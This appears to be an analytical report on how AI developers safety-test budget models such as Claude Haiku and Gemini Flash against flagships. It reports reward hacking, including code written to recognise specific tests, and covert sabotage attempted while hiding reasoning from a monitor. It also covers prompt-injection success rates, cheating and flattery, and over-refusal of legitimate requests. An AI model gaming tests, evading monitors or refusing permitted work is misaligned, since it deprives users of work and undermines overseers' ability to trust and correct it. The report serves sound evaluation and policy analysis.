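Anthropic addressed the problem by adding instructions to the system message and the file-reading tool. The first version raised Haiku 4.5's refusal rate to 96% but also made it refuse more legitimate security work, so Anthropic revised the wording before release. With the final version, Haiku 4.5 refused nearly every malicious request, more than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it also refused about one in eight permitted requests, while Sonnet 4.5 allowed them all. The instructions made both models cautious, but Sonnet 4.5, the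 larger model, was better at distinguishing malicious requests from permitted ones.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rank differently on prompt injection depending on whether Anthropic's classifier is on. Without it, hidden instructions succeeded more often against Haiku 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 when the models operated a computer. With it, the success rate fell by almost three-quarters for Haiku 4.5 but only about a fifth for Sonnet 4.5. The card does not explain why the same kind of filter helped the smaller model so much more. It shows that an ASL-2 model can have strong classifiers, since the defence against injections is separate from the biological-weapons filters that ASL-3 required.

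On average, Haiku 4.5's rate of reward hacking was roughly half of Haiku 3.5's and about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. On coding tasks that invite cheating, it more often wrote code that recognised the specific tests instead of solving the general problem. It did better on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, where the honest course is to give up and say so. A written warning against cheating reduced Sonnet 4.5's rate on these tasks by 33 percentage points, but Haiku 4.5's by only seven. Such warnings may therefore help developers less with the cheaper model.

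A test of social bias also showed a gap in comprehension. When the text contained enough information to answer a question about two people, Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90.7% for Opus 4.1. When the text left the answer open, all three avoided unfounded assumptions at least 98% of the time.

### What changed with Haiku 5.5

Anthropic made several of its tests harder before it tested Haiku 5.5, and it could run both Haikus on the new versions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests. It refused 0.82% of harmless requests, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic measured both Haiku 5.5 results with a near-final version of the system message for Claude.ai, its consumer service.

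Haiku 4.5's own system card reported an over-refusal rate of 0.02%, about 150 times lower than its rate in the new test. Since the model is the same, the difference must come mainly from the prompts, the system message or the grading. In the new test, Haiku 5.5 refused 0.82% of harmless requests, about a quarter of Haiku 4.5's rate, so comparing that figure with the old 0.02% would wrongly suggest that the new model refuses far more often. The reported results compare Haiku 5.5 only with Haiku 4.5, so they show an improvement within the budget tier but not how Haiku 5.5 ranks against Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

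Anthropic (2026) summarises agent-task results for sibling models on its Transparency Hub, a public site with short versions of its system cards. These models include Claude Mythos 5.1, from the company's most capable line. The tests measured the models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
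| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

The coding test used 61 forbidden requests, each run ten times. The computer-use test had 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Haiku 5.5's lead of 3.1 percentage points over both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in computer use is only three or four tasks, too few to establish that it is safer. Its gain of almost 24 points over Haiku 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. On these two tests, Haiku 5.5 refuses about as often as the other current models, and none of the four refuses more than nine in ten harmful requests.

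Haiku 5.5 had a higher refusal rate than Haiku 4.5, but it also assisted with more of the permitted security requests, 98.9% compared with 88.7%. Haiku 4.5's difficulty in distinguishing attack from defence had been its clearest weakness compared with Sonnet 4.5.

Results were more mixed in longer conversations. In tests where a simulated user gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful, Haiku 5.5 improved on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. On elections, its answers stayed appropriate throughout 99% of API conversations and 98% of Claude.ai conversations, and no other recent Claude model Anthropic tested did better. However, Help Net Security reports that performance on weapons declined when Anthropic tested the model through the API without a system message.

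By default, developers get the model without standing instructions, whereas Claude.ai conversations always include Anthropic's. A developer who writes none relies on the model's training and whatever classifiers and monitoring Anthropic runs in the background. The tests excluded those background protections. The classifiers should catch some of the chemical and biological weapons content that the model lets through, but they are not meant to cover guns or explosives. Anthropic also found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. It advises API developers to add their own safeguards, but many small developers use budget models and are unlikely to have built any.

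### Prompt injection

In 2025, Gray Swan tested Haiku 4.5 on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against agents, and the system card reports some of the best scores among 25 model variants. A year later, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts in 83.2% of cases on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. The result was worse because the attacks had improved and the benchmarks differ (the older one allowed at most ten attempts), not because the model deteriorated. Despite its good rank in 2025, the model had little protection against the newer attacks.

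On the newer benchmark, Haiku 5.5's rate was 7.1% and Opus 5.5's was 1.0%. Help Net Security reports that Sonnet 5.5 was also more resistant than Haiku 5.5. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 11% for Haiku 4.5, 0.5% for Haiku 5.5 and 0.07% for Opus 5.5. An attacker would then need about seven times as many tries against Opus 5.5 as against Haiku 5.5 for the same chance of success.

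Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness is in operating a computer through its graphical interface, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The rate within 15 attempts was 24.4% there, compared with 4.0% for tool use and 0.2% for coding. Anthropic describes the model as built for browser use, among other things, so customers who choose it to save money on browsing would be using it where it is least resistant.

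A second evaluation gave a much more favorable result. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5, about the same rate as against Anthropic's most advanced models. The attacker had succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 58% of coding attempts and 19% of computer-use attempts.

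The two results for computer use are hard to reconcile unless the attacks differ greatly in quality. At one success per 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 1.5% of the time, far below 24.4%. Most likely, the automated attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses in older models that Haiku 5.5 does not share, while the benchmark contains other attacks that still work. An attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 would be a stricter test. The benchmark figure is the safer guide for developers until someone reports results from such a test.

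Haiku 5.5 is a far better agent than Haiku 4.5, so lack of ability does not explain why it is much less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, compared with 15.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 83.9% for Sonnet 5.5. Better training is the natural explanation for the greater resistance to attacks, though the published summary does not describe what Anthropic changed.

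Gray Swan also tests Claude models independently for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests whose items the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The two models differ in price, but both belong to the upper part of Anthropic's range.

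### Hidden sabotage and honesty

Anthropic also tests whether a model can commit sabotage without being noticed. It tells the model to do an ordinary job and a harmful second task, such as installing a backdoor that would let an outsider into a computer system, while another model monitors the work. The test measures ability because the model is following instructions when it attempts the sabotage.

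Haiku 4.5 did poorly at carrying out a plan without a monitor detecting it when it reasoned in writing before acting, because its reasoning usually revealed the plan. Without written reasoning, it succeeded occasionally, but less often than other recent Claude models. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

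According to Anthropic, the gap exists because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try and the monitor caught most of its attempts. Only the refusals are evidence of better behaviour. The attempts failed because Haiku 5.5 is worse at concealment, a weakness that still protects users but that a more capable Haiku might not have. Anthropic rates the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour as low, the same rating as Sonnet 5.5, and notes that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk.

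Anthropic's claim about ordinary alignment in Haiku 5.5 is more modest than the one it made in 2025. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* reports fewer instances of misaligned behaviour and less willingness to take part in misuse than in Haiku 4.5, with no claim that Haiku 5.5 is the safest Claude model.

Results for Sonnet 5.5 suggest that honesty does not rise steadily with price either. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and false claims to have finished a task. On a public test of honesty under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than the older Sonnet 5.

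### Biology protections

Anthropic currently has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help in developing new ones. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and gives it the same protections as Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, including filters that detect and block attempts to get such help. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm.

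CB-1 covers almost the same danger that ASL-3 was designed for in 2025. In one generation, the budget tier has therefore gone from having no special biology filters to having the protections of a recent flagship, while its price for most requests fell by 90%. The filters are notable on a model this cheap because they add to the cost of every request.

Anthropic used only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's biological ability, as it had with Haiku 4.5, because the model is not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. The lighter testing matters less than it did for Haiku 4.5, because to justify leaving filters off that model, Anthropic needed good evidence that it lacked these abilities. Haiku 5.5 has the filters anyway, so underestimating its abilities at the CB-1 level would not change its safeguards.

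It could still matter for CB-2. Anthropic argues that Haiku 5.5 cannot reach that threshold because Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are all well ahead of it and do not reach the threshold themselves. This works if the smaller model is weaker at everything relevant, but Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and had trouble with long, open-ended research tasks. This one exception is too narrow to overturn Anthropic's conclusion, but it is a reason for developers not to assume that a small model is weaker than a large one at every task.

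### Are the lighter cyber protections justified?

Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but somewhat less strict than those on Anthropic's other recent models. They permit more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block techniques that attackers are more likely to use, including penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

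The main evidence for treating Haiku 5.5 more leniently is a test of multi-stage cyber operations, run with the safeguards off. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. On these figures, blocking a request to Haiku 5.5 prevents much less harm than blocking one to Opus 5.5. Lighter rules also help defenders, because fewer of their requests are blocked.

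If every attempt used the same number of tokens, an attacker would complete more challenges for the same money with Haiku 5.5 than with Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, but its completion rate is only about 20 times as high. The money for one Opus attempt would buy 40 Haiku attempts, which would complete an average of 1.3 challenges, compared with 0.68 for Opus. Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much as Haiku 5.5, so the money for one Sonnet attempt would buy 20 Haiku attempts, which would complete an average of 0.66 challenges, compared with 0.46 for Sonnet.

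That calculation probably overstates Haiku 5.5's advantage. Long operations tend to produce long prompts, and above 100,000 tokens Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much, which removes the advantage. Repetition also helps only with challenges the model can sometimes solve. An average of 3.3% over nine challenges could mean that a model solves one of them in 30% of attempts and the other eight never. An attacker who needs one of those eight would have to use a stronger model.

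Haiku 5.5 had some success with simple attacks. In another test, it tried to exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and executed code of its own choosing in four of 410 runs. That is only about 1%, but if the runs were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 70 runs. Up-to-date browsers should be safe because the flaws were already known, and the four successes may all have come from the same easy case. Still, Haiku 5.5 can sometimes write a working exploit, and its price makes 70 attempts affordable.

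Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released at the end of June 2026, poses a harder problem for the justification. Haiku 5.5 outperformed it on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing. *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, reports that Sonnet 5 scored 3.3% on a set of nine cyber operations challenges and Opus 5 scored 33.7%. Haiku 5.5 also scored 3.3%, but possibly on a different set. If the "other recent models" with stricter safeguards include Sonnet 5, then Anthropic is applying lighter rules to a model that is at least as good at writing exploits as one with stricter rules, and measured ability cannot be the whole reason for the difference.

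Anthropic may have chosen lighter rules for Haiku 5.5 partly for commercial reasons. It sells the model for high-volume work in which false alarms are expensive, and CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that the company told customers the new safeguards would not affect most everyday tasks. The low completion rate is good support for lighter rules on long, complex operations, where Haiku 5.5 is far behind Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but weaker support where an attacker wants a short piece of working code and can keep trying. In those cases, protection depends on the model's own training and the remaining blocks, and in Anthropic's coding test the model alone failed to refuse about 16% of malicious requests.

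## Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, and the rules on reusing another model's safety tests

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 for dangerous abilities, though less thoroughly than its larger models. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 based on its tests of another model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that Pro had reached none of the company's danger thresholds, and that Flash was unlikely to reach them because it was less capable than Pro.

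By July 2026, Google was applying a version of this argument to a Flash model that beat the Pro model on every benchmark Google listed for both. In August, Google ran its first full assessment of a Flash model and found that it had crossed a warning threshold for weapons-related knowledge that the Pro model had stayed below.

### What Google tests for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, Google's main capability thresholds, as levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Google sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. The April 2026 version of the framework added tracked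 capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

Gemini 3 Flash relied on Gemini 3 Pro's safety assessment, which was extensive. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts tried to get help from Pro with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios beyond what the web already offers, and found that it saved them time but added little else. In cybersecurity, Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set, which put it above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

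Some of this evidence also came from other models. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and outside testers also used an earlier version. Google judged that the final version had not changed materially, and ran limited extra CBRN tests on it as a precaution. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro with novices. The case for Gemini 3 Flash therefore depends on two inferences, from the earlier Pro to the final Pro and from the final Pro to Flash. Both are plausible, but a mistake in the first would carry over into the second.

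### Which models Google tested

The table follows the cards from mid-2025 to September 2026.

| Model | Card published | Basis for the dangerous-capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 (updated) | Relied on 2.5 Pro Preview |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Relied on 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Tested itself |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro |
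| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Tested itself |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Relied on 3.7 Flash |

Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety tests for four of the cheaper models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. The model stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyberattacks. Google ran additional cyber tests and concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

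The original argument was sound enough for the first of the four. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that the company's assessments showed the model was less capable than 3.1 Pro. The company built Flash-Lite for translation and classification, and it scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test on which 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%.

In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) dropped the earlier description of the cheaper model as less capable. It says 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", but finds no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the abilities that matter for severe harm. Of the 13 results it lists for both models, 3.5 Flash was ahead on ten, including operating a computer, coding in a terminal and using tools over many steps. Pro was ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, abstract puzzles and one test of handling long texts.

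Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that 3.6 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on all ten results given for both models. On one test of long software tasks, Flash scored 49% and Pro 12%. Google still called 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" at the time. The choice of tests may favor Flash, since it leaves out Humanity's Last Exam and the abstract puzzles, on which 3.5 Flash had been behind. But it includes MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, on which 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro 42.6%. AI research is one of the areas the framework covers, so a gap that large needed an explanation, and the card gives none. Google may have had an explanation, because it measures this risk with other tests.

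Google's cheapest tier matched or beat 3.1 Pro on some tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and the 3.6 Flash card from the same month, which gives Pro's results. Flash-Lite matched Pro at 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and beat it on a test of office work. Pro was ahead on the other seven shared results. Flash-Lite cost $0.30 per million input tokens and Pro cost $2.00. Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold. The same reason applied to Flash-Lite, but its card mentions no cyber tests.

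Google assessed 3.1 Pro in February, two months before it introduced the tracked capability levels. It published the cards for 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite after that change, but concluded only that the models are unlikely to reach a critical level. It gave no finding on the new, lower levels in any of the three cards.

### When Google tested Flash itself

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports the first full assessment of a Flash model in this series. The model reached two alert thresholds but no tracked or critical level.

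One was for cyberattacks, as with the Pro models, and the other was for CBRN. Some of the experts who probed the model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google still judged the model to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it to get certain details. Google released the model with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse.

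If Google had again relied on 3.1 Pro's safety tests, it would have correctly concluded that 3.7 Flash was below the critical levels, but it would have missed the CBRN alert. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at working out its own circumstances and could correctly tell when it was being tested, although it couldn't get around the test's restrictions. Part of the CBRN difference may come from changes Google made to its framework between the two assessments. An earlier revision had this kind of effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the old rules, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new ones, which Google considers better matched to real-world harm.

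The August result makes July's reliance on 3.1 Pro look outdated, though it doesn't establish that 3.6 Flash had reached the same threshold in July. Flash had overtaken Pro on most of the listed benchmarks in May, and the full test came three months and two releases later.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) goes back to relying on another model's test results. It uses those of 3.7 Flash because Google found no meaningful new abilities compared with that model. The reference model is a much better match this time, since it is the direct predecessor and only a month older. The weak point is the "safety buffer" on which Google's policy rests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached alert thresholds in two areas, which used up the buffer in both. Google had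 responded to the same situation with extra cyber tests for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but the 3.8 Flash card doesn't mention any extra tests in either area.

### What Google's own rule requires

Google's framework requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Google repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. The second condition leaves a lot to Google's judgement, because even a far better model doesn't need a new assessment if Google thinks the extra ability is harmless.

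The framework treats two models as versions of one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. According to the cards, 3.6 Flash is based on 3.5 Flash, which is based on 3 Flash, which is based on 3 Pro. If "based on" means sharing a training run, Google could treat them all as versions of 3 Pro and skip a full assessment each time. The cards don't explain the phrase, which could also refer to distillation.

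The framework also defines a frontier model as one whose agentic and reasoning abilities are near or above those of Google's other models. 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash fit that description on the published benchmarks, whatever their price. For models behind the frontier, the framework says only that Google "may" check whether they need an assessment.

Google had set out a similar policy for its longer reports in 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the model they come from. A family report may therefore not describe a cheap model accurately. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released the same month, had no system card.

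Google has since published more than its policy required, at least for 3.7 Flash, which has its own framework report. It still publishes much more about its flagships. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages in that model's safety report. The contents list of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests of jailbreak resistance, outside testing in several areas, and an assessment of cheating and overreach. The Flash and Flash-Lite model cards contain no figures on jailbreaks or cheating.

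### The automated safety scores

Google does test ordinary content safety on every Flash and Flash-Lite model. Automated tests check whether answers break Google's policies, for example on hate speech, harassment or dangerous content. Each model card reports the change from an earlier model in percentage points. In the first three columns below, a minus sign means fewer violations. A plus sign means an improvement in tone, which measures how the model words its refusals, but a worse result for unjustified refusals.

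| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | – |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
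| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Most of the changes since late 2025 are improvements. The clearest exception is 3.8 Flash in languages other than English. Google says the model "regressed slightly" there, but the 5.4-point regression is about as large as the improvement 3.6 Flash had made two months earlier.

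Text violations fell by 8.14 points in 3.5 Flash-Lite, but unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points. Google's explanation is that the model had become more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. In the main Flash line, unjustified refusals rose a little with each release after 3 Flash, then by a larger amount with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### Why the scores can't rank Flash against Pro

None of the cards gives the violation rate. If a new Flash model is 3.1 points better than its predecessor, its rate would be 6.9% if the predecessor broke policy on 10% of test prompts, but 0.9% if the predecessor did so on 4%. Pro's rate is also unknown, since its card reports only that 3.1 Pro was 0.10 points worse than 3 Pro. Comparing Flash with Pro would require a starting rate for each line, measured on the same prompts.

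The small changes for 3.1 Pro therefore don't show how safe it is. Pro may already have been so safe that it had little room to improve, or it may have been as unsafe as the older Flash models and stayed that way.

The figures imply some minimum violation rates, because a rate can't fall below zero. If 3.5 Flash-Lite is 8.14 points better than 3.1 Flash-Lite on text, the older model must have broken policy on at least 8.14% of those test prompts. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have failed at least 21.7% of the image tests. These rates include false alarms, and Google chooses prompts meant to provoke violations, so they don't describe ordinary use. But they are far above the failure rates of less than 1% that Anthropic reports for harmful requests to Haiku. The two companies' tests are too different for this gap to prove that Flash-Lite is less safe, and it mainly shows how much the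 missing starting rates matter.

Adding up the changes doesn't give a reliable total either. The text figures add up to a net worsening of about 1.1 points between 2.0 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but Google warns that it keeps revising the tests and that results in different cards aren't directly comparable. Using the same prompts throughout might give a different total.

Some table footnotes also conflict with the column headings about which model is the baseline. In the card for 3.1 Flash-Lite, the column heading lists 2.5 Flash-Lite as the comparison for tone, but a footnote lists Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the headings list the direct predecessor, but the footnotes list Gemini 3 Flash. These footnotes look like text left over from older cards, but a reader can't be sure which baseline is right.

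Google's human testing comes closest to a direct comparison of the tiers. From 3.5 Flash onwards, its specialist testers compared each Flash and Flash-Lite model with 3.1 Pro on problems outside Google's strict policies, and found "no egregious concerns". Google publishes no scores for these comparisons. The finding rules out a glaring problem, but there could still be a moderate gap between the tiers.

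The blogger thezvi found a related problem in Google's report on Argon. thezvi says Google compared Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with 3.1 Pro on others, choosing whichever made Argon look better, most clearly on flattery of users. A table of all three models' results on each measure would have shown how a budget model compares with a flagship.

### Did Gemini 2.5 Flash get less safe?

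Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) confirms press reports from spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The April 2025 preview's rate of policy violations was 4.1 percentage points higher than 2.0 Flash's on text and 9.6 points higher on images. In the final version, those gaps grew to 8.7 and 12.9 points. In other languages, the preview did slightly better than 2.0 Flash, but the final version did slightly worse.

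Google offers two explanations. First, it trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and to answer requests that older models had wrongly refused, and instruction-following rose by 33.5 points. Second, its reviewers checked the flagged answers, and Google says almost all were false alarms or minor violations, mainly sexually suggestive or hateful material that users had explicitly asked for, often in fiction.

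In separate tests, evaluators outside the development team used prompts the developers hadn't seen and found 2.5 Flash about as safe as 2.0 Flash. That is good evidence against a serious decline, but an 8.7-point rise in violations on one set of tests should usually come with some rise on another. Either the hidden prompts covered more serious matters, where the two models really were alike, or many of the extra violations were false alarms. The card gives no numbers for the hidden tests, so we can't tell which from the card.

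So the report was correct about the scores, but 2.5 Flash had most likely become more permissive with offensive material without becoming much more dangerous. Budget models can change like this from one release to the next, which is a good reason to test each one for content safety regardless of the flagship's results.

### How far a stronger sibling's results go

If a small model is no better than its larger, more capable sibling at any of the abilities a dangerous task needs, and the larger model can't do the task, then the small one can't either. This argument is valid for dangerous capabilities, and it saves companies the expense of repeating expert tests on every cheap model.

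It is hard to show that the small model is no better at the relevant abilities. Comparing overall capability isn't enough, because a model can be worse on average but better at one thing that matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash was behind on academic questions but ahead on agent tasks and coding. Agent and coding skills probably matter more for cyberattacks, so Google was right to test cyberattack ability separately. Similarly, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 beat larger Claude models on part of a biology test.

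Cost also complicates the argument. Google's cyber assessments estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of a major attack, taking into account the price of running the model. With that price included, 3.1 Pro performed considerably worse with Deep Think, its more powerful mode, than without it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost an eighth as much as 3.1 Pro. As with Haiku 5.5, a weaker model could therefore be better value for an attacker on tasks that it and a stronger model can both do. This advantage may be small where skilled labour makes up most of an attack's cost.

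The argument also fails when the flagship may have reached a dangerous level, because its results then can't clear a smaller model. The blogger thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds. In such cases, the company has to test the smaller model or give it the flagship's safeguards.

The budget model this applies to is Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a "daily driver" for agent work, and Hindustan Times, in *Google’s Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models*, expects it to succeed 3.8 Flash. Business Today reports that it scored 57% on a test of work in a terminal, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash. That looks like a material increase in performance under Google's rule, so the 2026 Flash results would be a poor substitute for new safety tests. Argon's results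 wouldn't be much better, since Hydrogen slightly outscores Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, and reaches 54 to Argon's 50 when allowed to reason longer.

Refusals, jailbreak resistance and conduct as an agent depend only partly on a model's capabilities. GPT-4o mini refused far fewer harmful agent tasks than GPT-4o, while Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on tests of misaligned behaviour. Nobody could have predicted either result from the larger model's scores.

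Google relies on a related model's tests only for severe risks, and tests content safety separately for each model. Its model cards for cheaper models give little detail on other risks. The cards for 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash all state that Google has strengthened its safeguards and is still working on jailbreak resistance, but they don't give a jailbreak success rate. None of the Flash or Flash-Lite cards gives a rate for prompt injection. Business Today reports that Hydrogen has improved safeguards against incorrect or unintended actions when using tools, but gives no figure.

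Those figures would be useful because, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Hydrogen agents also work under larger models, including Neon. The blogger thezvi calls Argon's resistance to prompt injection world-class, but Hydrogen's could be very different.

### What the law requires for a small model

Regulators also have to decide whether a cheap model needs its own safety documents or can share a larger model's. The European Union's AI Act has a basic set of rules that applies equally to Flash models and flagships. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*, providers have duties under Article 53 for every general-purpose model on the EU market. These duties cover documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright, and a summary of the training data, but they don't include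 testing for dangerous abilities.

Those tests fall under stricter rules for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary EU Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Its version of the sibling argument lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process. The main benefit is that the company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that model.

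The Code's conditions are stricter than the reasoning in Google's cards. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards likely to raise the risk. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could plausibly have met these conditions with 3.1 Pro as its reference. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have had trouble meeting the benchmark condition, at least for AI research, if MLE-Bench counts as relevant. Because the conditions also cover tendencies and safeguards, a small model that refuses less or has fewer filters could fail them even if it is less capable.

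California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by computing power alone. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

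Whether a smaller model needs a report in California therefore depends on how the company made it. If the company trained a small network from scratch on a larger model's outputs, using fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the model falls outside the definition, however capable it is. If the company modified the larger model, the original training counts towards the total, and the result could need a report. Google doesn't publish how much computing power it used to train its Flash models or explain what "based on Gemini 3 Pro" means, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

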